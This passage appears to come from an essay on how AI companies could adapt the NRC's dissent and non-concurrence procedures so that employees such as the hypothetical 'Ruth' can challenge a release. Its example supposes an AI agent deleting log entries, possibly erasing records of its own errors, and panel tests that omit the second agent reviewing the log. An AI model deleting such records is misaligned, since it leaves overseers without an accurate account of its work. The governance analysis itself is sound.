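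The panel might then run the saved version 200 times and find deletions in 13 runs. If the agent removed long entries whether or not they recorded errors, and left short error messages alone, the panel could reasonably reject Ruth's concern and publish those results inside the company. She might reply that the panel had left out the second agent that normally reviews the log. Like Peck, she would be objecting that the test conditions were easier than the ones that matter, and the company could answer her with another day of testing.

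If such panels had three people working full time for 15 business days on each of ten cases a year, they would take 450 working days, or about two full-time jobs. A company that develops advanced AI can afford this. Most concerns would never need a panel, because a colleague could explain the issue or an engineer could fix it first.

Timing is a harder problem, because Ruth's company plans to release the agent in a month. The NRC's old target of 135 business days would be far too long, and even the new target could take up most of that month. She also needs to object before the release, when the company may not yet have an official position for her to challenge. The NRC's non-concurrence process suits her case better because it deals with disagreements over drafts. Her company could attach her objection to the release report, so that whoever approves the release has to read it and answer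 it in writing. If the panel had not finished by the release date, the company could delay the release or launch the agent without access to anything it could damage.

The NRC also has features that a company cannot copy by writing a new policy. Its staff are public servants, and it charges plants fees to cover its costs but does not profit from them. An employee can take a concern to an Inspector General or to Congress, and the public can request the agency's records under freedom of information law. An AI company's managers may have bonuses, shares and a launch date that depend on rejecting the concern. Critics can doubt the NRC's independence when the head of an office judges that office's own work, and they would have much more reason to doubt a company's independence when the head of a product judges the work on that product.

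A company would therefore need stronger safeguards than the NRC has. Someone with no role in the release should choose the panel and make the decision, and appeals should go to a board committee that can commission its own tests. When the company's staff cannot judge a technical question, at least one panel member should come from outside and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company could omit confidential details from the published decision, as the NRC does, but should let Ruth read the full reasons, since she has already seen the model.
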